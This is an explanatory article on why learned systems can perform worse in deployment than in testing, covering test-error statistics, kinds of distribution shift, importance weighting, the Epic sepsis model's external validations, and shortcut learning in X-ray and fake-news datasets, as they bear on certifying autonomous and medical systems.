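# Why machine-learning systems can behave differently in deployment than in testing, and what that means for certifying autonomous systems

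## What a laboratory test of a learned system can show

In machine learning, an algorithm fits a general-purpose mathematical function to examples, so programmers don't have to write the software's rules by hand. Engineers use it in self-driving cars, drones, warehouse robots and programs that read medical scans. A learned system is one whose behaviour depends partly on numbers produced by this fitting. Its developers test it on a sample of situations before release. After release it encounters situations that differ from the sample, and it sometimes performs worse than anyone expected from the test. Whoever approves the system, whether an aviation authority, a vehicle regulator or a hospital, must judge how far a good test result applies to those new situations.

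*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) uses automatic braking to show why certifying a learned system is harder than approving ordinary software. In a conventional braking program, a designer decides in advance how the car will respond to each radar reading and speed, then writes those decisions as code. Colleagues can review the code and test it against the decisions. Nobody explicitly makes those decisions for a learned braking system. The car's response to a particular scene appears only when the car encounters that scene, after testing and certification are over.

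### How a model gets its score

Most systems that recognise things in images are built by supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with its correct answer, or label, such as "pedestrian". The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most image recognition uses deep neural networks, which are layered functions with millions or billions of parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the examples, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, notes that training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even zero loss on the training examples would guarantee nothing about the model's performance on new images.

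A model can do well on examples by memorising them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorises every answer, while the other learns the patterns and gets 90% right. If the exam reuses old questions, the memoriser does better, with 100%. If the questions are new, the memoriser may be lost, while the other student may well still get 90%.

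Developers therefore hold some examples back from training. They fit the parameters on a training set, choose between candidate models on a validation set, and ideally use the test set only once, at the end. The model's test error is the share of test cases it gets wrong.

For deep networks, nearly all the evidence of performance on new data comes from this last measurement. Learning theory can guarantee in advance a limit on the gap between training error and true error, based on how flexible the model is. But for deep networks, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, those guarantees would require perhaps trillions of examples on tasks where thousands are enough in practice. Practitioners therefore mostly forgo advance guarantees and measure the error after training.

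### What the score is an estimate of

Here, a distribution is how often each kind of situation, with its correct answer, occurs in a given setting. Two hospitals' patients, for example, make up two different distributions. A model's true error is the share of cases it would get wrong in an endless stream drawn from one distribution. Nobody can observe the true error, but the test error estimates it, much as a poll estimates a vote.

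How good the estimate is follows from a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For a single fixed model and n independent test cases, Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give it in their lecture notes in this form:

P( |test error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more. Setting the right side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, ε is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So if a model gets 300 of 10,000 cases wrong, an assessor can put its true error rate between roughly 1.6% and 4.4%. The formula requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it holds even for a black-box model, whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner computation they cannot readily follow. Because the formula assumes the worst case over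 all error rates, sharper formulas give a narrower margin when errors are rare.

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A margin of one percentage point in either direction takes about 18,400 cases. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000 because it uses a version of the inequality that covers misses in only one direction.

The statistical guarantee from a test depends on conditions that are easy to break. The test cases have to be independent, and 10,000 video frames from one afternoon's drive are not, since neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. The developers also have to settle on the model before they look at its test score. Suppose a team tries twenty models on one test set, with a 5% risk of a misleading score for each. The guarantee no longer rules out a misleading score among the twenty, and the team will naturally favour the model with the highest score.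 The problem is worse if the team designs its second model after seeing the first one's score, because the design then uses information about the test set.

The most important condition for approval is that the field cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Dive into Deep Learning remarks that without some such assumption "we would be dead in the water". The usual laboratory procedure cannot reveal whether the condition holds because, as Lohn points out, developers almost always pick the test set at random from the same pool of samples as the training set. Anything missing from that pool is missing from both sets. If nobody recorded any driving in snow, the model never trains on snow, the test never includes it, and the score stays high.

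Suppose a model that reads X-rays misreads 1% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones, and that 5% of the test cases are unusual. Its test error will be close to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. At a second hospital, where 30% of cases are unusual, the same model's error is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.7%. This is far outside the 1.4-point margin, even though the test was sound. Testing on a million more cases from the first hospital would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but the estimate would still be nearly 5 points too low for the second hospital.

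Medical imaging systems can behave differently in deployment than in testing. The National Academies report that this happens frequently when developers train a system on data from a university hospital and then install it somewhere with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Such a difference between the training or test distribution and the field is called distribution shift. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if operations concentrate on a region the training data covered poorly.

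### Three meanings of "learning from the environment"

People say of very different systems that they learn from their environment, and a test score is worth something different for each.

A "learned system" is often just a model that developers trained on recordings of the world and then froze. Its parameters stay the same after release until someone deliberately updates them. The Hoeffding calculation applies directly to such a model as long as conditions in the field resemble those in the test. A car whose maker collects recordings from the road and retrains the model every few months still runs a frozen model between updates. But each update produces a new model, and the earlier test score applies only to the model that was tested.

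The phrase can also mean reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into an action. Crashing real machines to generate experience is costly and dangerous, so most of the trial and error usually happens in simulation. The National Academies describe a common sequence in which human operators first steer the system to supply good examples, and early versions of the controller then add variety. Developers can freeze the finished policy like any other model, but it has learned from the practice environment.

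A learned system's performance in a test may hold only under the conditions tested. The National Academies report that a learned drone-racing policy beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after the organisers changed the track slightly.

In online learning, a system's parameters keep changing in response to new experience while it is in use. After the first change, the model in use is no longer the one that passed the test, so it no longer meets Hoeffding's requirement of a fixed model, even if its surroundings stay the same. Limited forms of online learning are easier to defend. For example, a self-driving car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can check within seconds whether it was right, and its software can use the result to adjust a few numbers that convert raw confidence into probabilities. Beyond such limited forms, the National Academies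 list real-time adaptation among the subjects that still need research.

### The vocabulary of approval

Safety engineers start by listing the ways a system could hurt someone. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is low enough for society to tolerate.

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose safely in real use. An emergency brake that stops the car within the specified distance passes verification, but it can still fail validation if the specification omits cyclists.

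Both checks need a defined operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate (for example, only on freeways in daylight and good weather). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft United Nations rules for automated driving, lists a description of the ODD and a safety case among the things manufacturers must supply. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation, built around such a case, for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an independent body, that a system meets the requirements for its stated use.

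By itself, a test score is weak evidence in a safety case. The best image classifier cited in a National Academies survey of the field through 2024 correctly classified 97.0% of the photographs in a standard benchmark. Safety-critical systems commonly have to keep their error rate to one in a billion. The two figures are not quite comparable, since safety standards often count failures per hour of operation and the benchmark counts them per picture. Lohn calculated that, at ten images a second and with every mistake counted as a failure, a classifier would need 99.999997% accuracy to reach even the most lenient aviation level, one failure in a thousand hours. Designers have to make up the difference elsewhere in the system, for example with radar that still works when the camera's object recognition fails.

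### Data in place of a specification

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers break the system's requirements into smaller ones until each component has a written specification. They then trace each line of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. This lets them find untested requirements and question any code that serves no requirement.

A reviewer can trace little in a learned component, because no single one of its millions of parameters corresponds to a requirement. The National Academies write that its specification "is a set of training examples". The missing requirements are also hard to write, because there is no agreed way to state in terms of pixels that a picture contains a car. For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise told a conference of aviation authorities that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data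 and the learning process behind it. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, goes further and calls the older, requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying such systems.

Data are also always an incomplete specification. A picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2 to the power 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than three thousand digits, and no data set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that an input lying between two training examples gets an output lying between their labels. Dietterich proposes checking this directly by moving along the line between two neighbouring examples and finding the point where the model's output departs furthest from a straight-line blend. A small departure means the function behaves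 well there. But the mathematical methods for finding that point may not scale to large networks, and the check covers only the gaps between examples, not the inputs beyond them.

The National Academies propose restoring some of the lost traceability by writing requirements for the data. Designers would divide the ODD into scenarios and state how much data the component needs for each one and which features must vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. A separate team would collect the data for verification. A reviewer could then trace each scenario to its data and the measured error, which is an improvement on a single average score. The method still depends on the designers having thought of every important way the world can vary, and the committee concedes that nobody can check this before deployment.

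Human drivers have no specification either, and society licenses them after a short exam. Lohn considers treating learned systems as operators in this way and finds the idea promising, though not a near-term solution. A manufacturer installs the same model in every car, so a flaw in it affects the whole fleet, while human drivers differ enough that they are unlikely all to make the same mistake at once. Uniformity also helps, because engineers can test one model more thoroughly than would be practical for each driver. An exam for people also relies on long experience of how those who pass it later behave, and there is much less experience of that kind with neural networks.

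A test score applies to one model and one distribution of data, but the assessor must decide whether to approve a machine for use in a hospital ward or on a road. Even if the score is calculated correctly, the assessor therefore still has most of the work to do, which is to establish what would have to be true for the result to hold in the field.

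## Working out how the field differs from the test

Field conditions almost never match the test exactly, so the assessor needs to know what kind of difference there is. Some differences change the error rate by an amount the assessor can calculate from the existing test results. Others can be detected only by checking the system's answers in the field.

Let x stand for an input, such as a camera image, and y for its correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it splits into two factors in either of two ways:

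P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sorted distribution shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x | y) is how likely each input is for a given answer.

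### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y | x), stays fixed. A car tested mostly by day may drive mostly at night in service. Its cameras then record more dark images, but an image showing a pedestrian should still be labelled "pedestrian".

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays fixed. More patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift.

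In concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. Suppose a factory starts rejecting parts with small scratches, which it used to accept. The parts look the same as before, but the correct answer for a scratched part is now "reject".

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Field data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) | P(y \| x) | Unlabelled inputs reveal the change, but only labels can confirm that P(y \| x) held |
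| Label | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Labels, or the rate of each model output if P(x \| y) held |
| Concept | P(y \| x) | P(x) | Labelled inputs only |
| Novelty | New kinds of object appear | Nothing for certain | People inspecting field recordings, and in part automatic novelty detection |

The kind of shift to expect depends partly on whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give card fraud as an example of the first, since the customer's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraudulent. They allow covariate shift only in problems of this kind. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so label shift is the natural assumption. Concept shift in diagnosis would be a change in P(x | y), for example if a new strain of a virus produced different symptoms.

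Assuming the wrong kind of shift leads to wrong estimates. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient has a cough. Under covariate shift, the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia would stay constant however many people were coughing. During an epidemic that chance can rise substantially, so an assessor who assumed covariate shift would underestimate the number of patients with pneumonia.

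Several factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such combinations rarer than the pure kinds and, in 2012, impossible to solve. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a basic limit on methods that use only unlabelled data. If two fields supply identical streams of images but have different correct answers, such a method must give the same output for both, so it can't be right about both. More unlabelled images improve the estimate of P(x) but don't show which field the system is in. Guarantees without field labels are still possible under covariate or label shift, because each of those assumptions excludes most of the alternatives in advance. An assessor who accepts such a guarantee also accepts the assumption, and should ask for the reasons behind it.

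### Where the differences come from

The National Academies trace distribution shift to three causes. First, the training data may cover part of the operational design domain poorly. A model that learned stop signs from clear pictures will struggle with signs in harsh weather, and a robot's success at grasping objects drops sharply when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Second, developers may have built the training data in simulation, often because real recordings of rare and dangerous events are hard to get. Third, an algorithm that minimises average error tends to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common.

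The way people collect data can make it differ from the field from the start. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe lenders who train their next model only on people the previous one accepted, because they have no repayment records for the applicants they turned down. Remote sensors that break down at different rates leave some areas over-represented in the data.

Novelty is harder to deal with than any change in proportions. The National Academies call roads, hospitals and similar settings open worlds, where a system will encounter new kinds of objects, vehicles or diseases even within its operational design domain. Ideally the system would notice that an object is new and respond cautiously, but a neural network may be unable to do this because it learns to represent only the aspects of an image that its training task required. If width alone were enough to separate cars from bicycles in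 the training data, the network might have no internal feature that distinguishes an electric scooter from a bicycle, and it would classify the scooter as a bicycle with high confidence. Training on more varied data reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

### Correcting a test score for a different mix

When the field contains the same kinds of situation as the test but in different proportions, an assessor can correct the score without running a new test. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of day images and 8% of night images. If 10% of the test images are night images, the measured error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. If 60% of the images in deployment are night images, the same detector's error rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8%, or 5.2%.

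The correction is called importance weighting. Each test image gets a weight equal to its probability in the field divided by its probability in the test:

w(x) = P_field(x) / P_test(x)

An assessor can estimate the error rate in service by weighting the test images. Suppose a test has 900 day images and 100 night images, but 60% of driving in the service is at night. Each image's weight is the share of its condition in the service divided by its share in the test. A day image therefore has a weight of 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and a night image has a weight of 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. If the system makes 9 errors on the day images and 8 on the night images, the weighted error rate is (9 × 0.44 + 8 × 6) / 1,000, or about 5.2%. The only thing the assessor needs to know about the service is its share of night driving, which can be worked out from a timetable.

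This correction makes the estimate less certain, because most of it now rests on 100 night images. If chance had produced 5 night errors instead of 8, the estimate would have been 3.4%. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here that is 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²), or about 265. Replacing 1,000 with 265 in Hoeffding's formula widens the margin from 4.3 to 8.3 percentage points in either direction.

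Weighting for several factors at once reduces the effective sample size much further. If rain were as under-represented as night, and independent of it, weighting for both would leave an effective sample size of about 70. A third such factor would reduce it to about 19. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect this loss to the number of features that describe each input, and recommend reducing that number before weighting. However, a feature left out of the weights may affect the error.

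Weighting by day and night also assumes that the service's nights resemble the test's nights. If the developers recorded the night test data on lit city streets but the service runs on dark country roads, the 8% figure doesn't apply and the corrected score is wrong.

Weighting the test results cannot estimate the error rate in fog if the test contained no foggy images, because the weight would be the field probability of fog divided by zero. An assessor who knows that 5% of the service will run in fog can still put limits on the total error. The other 95% contributes 0.95 × 5.2%, or 4.9%, if it has the mix already described. Fog adds between 0 and 5 percentage points, so the total error lies between 4.9% and 9.9%. Only foggy images labelled with the correct answers would narrow that range.

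### An alarm that becomes mostly false

Label shift can make a system much less useful even when it recognises each class as well as it did in testing. For example, a medical alarm might go off for 90% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and stay silent for 95% of those without it (its specificity). At a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the alarm would go off correctly for 900 of every 10,000 patients and falsely for 450, so 67% of alarms would be correct. At a general hospital where 1% have the disease, the same number of patients would produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% would be correct.

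Overall accuracy rises slightly with the same change, from 94.5% to about 95%, because the alarm is better at recognising healthy patients than sick ones, and healthy patients now make up a larger share. A regulator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the alarm works a little better at the general hospital, even though about six in seven alarms there are false.

If P(x | y) is fixed, an assessor can estimate the new prevalence without diagnosing anyone. Let a be the share of patients who set off the alarm and π the unknown prevalence. Then a = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π), which rearranges to π = (a − 0.05) / 0.85. The general hospital's alarm goes off for 5.85% of patients, so the estimated prevalence is 1%.

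Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes. Their method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for a black-box model, even if the model is inaccurate or biased. However, every class in the field must have appeared in the training data, and the model's outputs must differ enough between classes, since an alarm that went off equally often for sick and healthy patients would give no information about prevalence.

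The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the alarm has the same sensitivity and specificity in the hospital as in testing. Suppose the hospital uses a different scanner and the alarm's specificity there is 94%. The alarm then goes off for 6.84% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 2.2%, which is more than double the true figure and can't be identified as wrong from the unlabelled data.

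### A limit on the error in the field

Importance weighting and the prevalence formula each require an assumption about what stayed fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that does without one. They call the test setting the source and the field the target. Leaving out a margin for the finite number of samples, the result for a yes-or-no classifier is

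target error ≤ source error + ½ · d + λ

The source error is the model's error in the setting where developers tested it, which the test score estimates.

The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that models of this type could pick up. Any two models from the family the developers were choosing from will disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models. Researchers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, because they can measure how often two models disagree without knowing which one is right. In practice, they approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does no better than guessing, they take the divergence to be small.

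The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error (source error plus target error) that any single model in the family can achieve.

The proof compares the developers' model with this best joint model. In the field, the developers' model can be wrong only where the joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most half of d higher in the field than in the test. In the test, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the formula.

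For the pedestrian detector, the limit is far too loose to support an approval. Two models that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image would disagree on 10% of the test images and 60% of the images in service. Half of d is therefore 50 percentage points, which makes the limit 51.7% plus λ, while the true error is 5.2%. The limit is so high because the formula covers the worst pair of models in the family, and real models are rarely that bad.

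The factory that changed its rule on scratches shows why λ matters. Suppose 10% of parts are scratched and the model was perfect under the old rule, so the source error is zero. The parts look the same as before, so d is also zero. Yet the model now gets 10% of parts wrong. Any single model has to give one answer for a scratched part, which will be wrong under one of the two rules, so λ is 10%. The formula gives exactly the right error in this case, but calculating λ requires knowing that the rule changed.

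Calculating λ requires an error rate in the field, which can't be measured without correct answers for field cases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a first analysis of how to estimate λ reliably, but this also needs some labelled data from the field. An assessor who has such data can use it to measure the system's own error directly. By Hoeffding's formula, 1,000 independent labelled cases would be enough to estimate that error to within 4.3 percentage points.

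Many methods for adapting a model to a new setting reduce the divergence by adjusting the model's internal features until data from the two settings look alike. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) argues that most of these methods ignore λ, so it is unclear how much the theory guarantees about them. The paper also shows that a small λ does not ensure a useful guarantee. If the formula compares the developers' model only with the best joint model, then when λ is zero it reduces to the statement that the target error is at most the source error plus the difference between the two, which is true of any two numbers.

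Ben-David and colleagues expected disagreements about the correct answer to be small in practice. That is reasonable for their examples, because people mostly agree on which emails are spam and which words are nouns, but doctors agree much less about which patients have sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from the hospital's records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

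In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation of the model on patients at their own hospital. NHLBI, the US health institute that supported the work, summarizes the results in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). According to Patient Safety Solutions, its specificity was 83%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified only 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

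Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. The Michigan team measured 0.63, compared with the developer's figures of 0.77 to 0.83.

Part of this gap came from a disagreement about how to define y. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used criteria from the US public health agency and Medicare. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based only on billing codes was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

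A later study found that the model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model may have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. When researchers gave it only data from before any treatment or medical test, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

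Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside studies than in the company's own, and that results differed widely between sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC in the review was 0.65, according to TechTarget. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that individual studies have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, which is wide enough to support opposite conclusions about the model.

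In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, but the study can't show how much of the gain came from the local adjustment, because no site used the new version without it.

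The differences between hospitals remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the developer advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

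Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the definition of sepsis. They trained the second version of the model on the records of one Massachusetts hospital group and ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing doctors the scores. They then evaluated the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis, so the patients and the model stayed the same and only y, the sepsis label, changed.

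| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis but scored highest when tested against SEP-1. Even so, at a typical setting about 7% of its alerts were correct under SEP-1, compared with 11% under Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients meet the SEP-1 definition. A hospital therefore has to choose a definition before it can measure how many alerts will be false.

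Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

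## Checking whether the system passed the test for the wrong reason

A hospital that validates a model on its own patients learns how often the model is right, but not which features of the data it relies on. If the model relies on something that just happens to accompany the disease at that hospital, its accuracy can fall sharply when a scanner, ward or form changes. The original Epic sepsis model may have partly relied on such features, since it did no better than chance on data from before any treatment or test.

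A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not in deployment. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, the model can score well by using only the colour of the ground. It will mistake a camel in a green field for a cow.

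Ordinary training does not discourage this shortcut, because the loss depends only on how well the outputs match the labels. If the ground and the animal's shape predict the label equally well, using either gives the same loss, and training tends to produce a model that uses whichever is easier to extract from the pixels. In a test set drawn at random from the same photographs, the ground also predicts the label, so a model that relies on it still scores well.

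In some data sets, a model has to use a shortcut to get the best test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored them would score worse. But in practice the model is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgment, so the marks would be missing.

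### When an X-ray reveals the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on another institution's X-rays than on held-out X-rays from their own.

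A network trained to recognise where an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the source helps predict pneumonia, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed it, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. A pneumonia model trained on both collections reached an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out images from Mount Sinai and NIH, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given 0.86 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test images.

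Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe the mechanism with a formula. Let s stand for features that reveal an image's source but have nothing to do with the disease, such as the lettering in a corner. Then

P(disease | s) = Σ P(disease | hospital) · P(hospital | s)

where the sum runs over the hospitals. The second factor, how well the features identify the hospital, usually stays the same in the field. The first is the share of patients at each hospital who have the disease, and it can change at any time. Tan and colleagues give the example of a clinic whose training notes came from patients selected because they were likely to abuse drugs. If the clinic later sends notes from all its patients, a model that has learned to associate the clinic with drug abuse will overestimate it.

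A model can score well above chance at detecting pneumonia just by recognizing which hospital each X-ray came from. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 340 patients at the first and 10 at the second have pneumonia. The model gives every patient at the first hospital the same high score and every patient at the second the same low score. Its AUROC is the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. The sick patient scores higher in (340/350) × (990/1,650), or 58%, of pairs. In another 41%, both patients come from the same hospital and tie, so the AUROC is about 0.79.

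An assessor can repeat this calculation for any data set that combines several sources, and train a model to predict the source, as Zech's team did. If the source is easy to recognise and the share of positive cases differs between sources, the pooled test score is suspect. The pneumonia model had probably learned some real signs of disease too, because knowing the hospital could not have helped it rank the patients from Indiana against one another. One remedy is to sample the training data so that every source has the same share of positive cases. Tan and colleagues found this to be a strong baseline compared with more elaborate methods.

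### A fake-news test that rewarded house style

Shortcuts are easier to examine in text because people can read the cues. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular collection of 44,898 news articles on which researchers routinely report accuracy above 98%. All the genuine articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and all the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A model could therefore get the right answer by recognising the publisher.

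Verma used only simple classifiers that give each word or pair of words a weight, and varied the data and the test. Verma first looked for obvious giveaways. A classifier given only each article's topic label got every answer right, because the genuine and fake articles shared no topic labels. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

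Removing all of these lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 0.9935 to 0.9814. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake (precision) with the share of fake articles that get flagged (recall). Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words, the score was 0.926. The remaining signal was spread throughout the writing. "Said" and weekday names were signs of a genuine article, while "video" and "featured image" were signs of a fake one.

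Verma then trained the models on some topics and tested them on others. For example, the genuine articles covered US politics in training and world news in testing. The main measure was average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the articles from most to least suspicious, notes at each fake article what share of the articles down to that point are fake, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking gives 1. The best simple classifier's average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475.

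| How Verma split the articles | Average precision, simple classifier | Average precision, DistilBERT | F1, simple classifier | F1, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 |
| By date | 0.9964 | 0.9999 | 0.9774 | 0.9922 |
| By topic | 0.9475 | 0.8711 | 0.8067 | 0.2592 |

Much of the simple classifier's fall in F1 came from label shift, since 46% of the articles in the random test were fake but only 12% in the topic test. When Verma resampled the topic test to restore the original share, F1 rose from 0.8067 to 0.9427. Average precision also tends to fall when fakes are rarer, although Verma treats it as immune to this effect. But in the test split by date, only 11% of the articles were fake and average precision was still 0.9964, so rarity explains little of its fall to 0.9475 on the topic test.

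The split by date failed to expose the shortcut because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period. Testing on newer data, a common way to make a test more realistic, exposes a shortcut only if the cue the model relies on has changed.

DistilBERT, a neural language model with about 66 million parameters, beat the simple classifier on the random test but did much worse on the topic test, where it labelled nearly everything fake. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics, so a developer would have had no warning. When Verma tried the models on 1,267 fact-checked political statements from another collection, their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and all of them were less accurate than labelling every statement "real". The statements averaged 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, which may explain part of that failure.

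The study of the simple classifiers took about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor. Verma recommends training a model on the metadata alone, training one on 1–2% of the data, counting duplicates between the training and test sets, and holding out a whole topic or source. The assessor of a driving system could similarly train a model on only the time, place and camera number of each recording, and hold out an entire city. A high score from the metadata alone would mean that the recordings contain a shortcut, but the driving system might not use it.

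### Retraining the model and comparing the copies

Two models with the same design, training data and test score can behave differently in the field. D'Amour and colleagues trace this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with similar test error, just as the equation x + y = 10 has many equally valid solutions, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 5. Which model the procedure returns may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples.

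D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details of this kind. The copies did about equally well on the ordinary test, but in every application the team found evidence that their results on stress tests varied. For example, copies of a model that grades eye disease did about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras but differed more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data.

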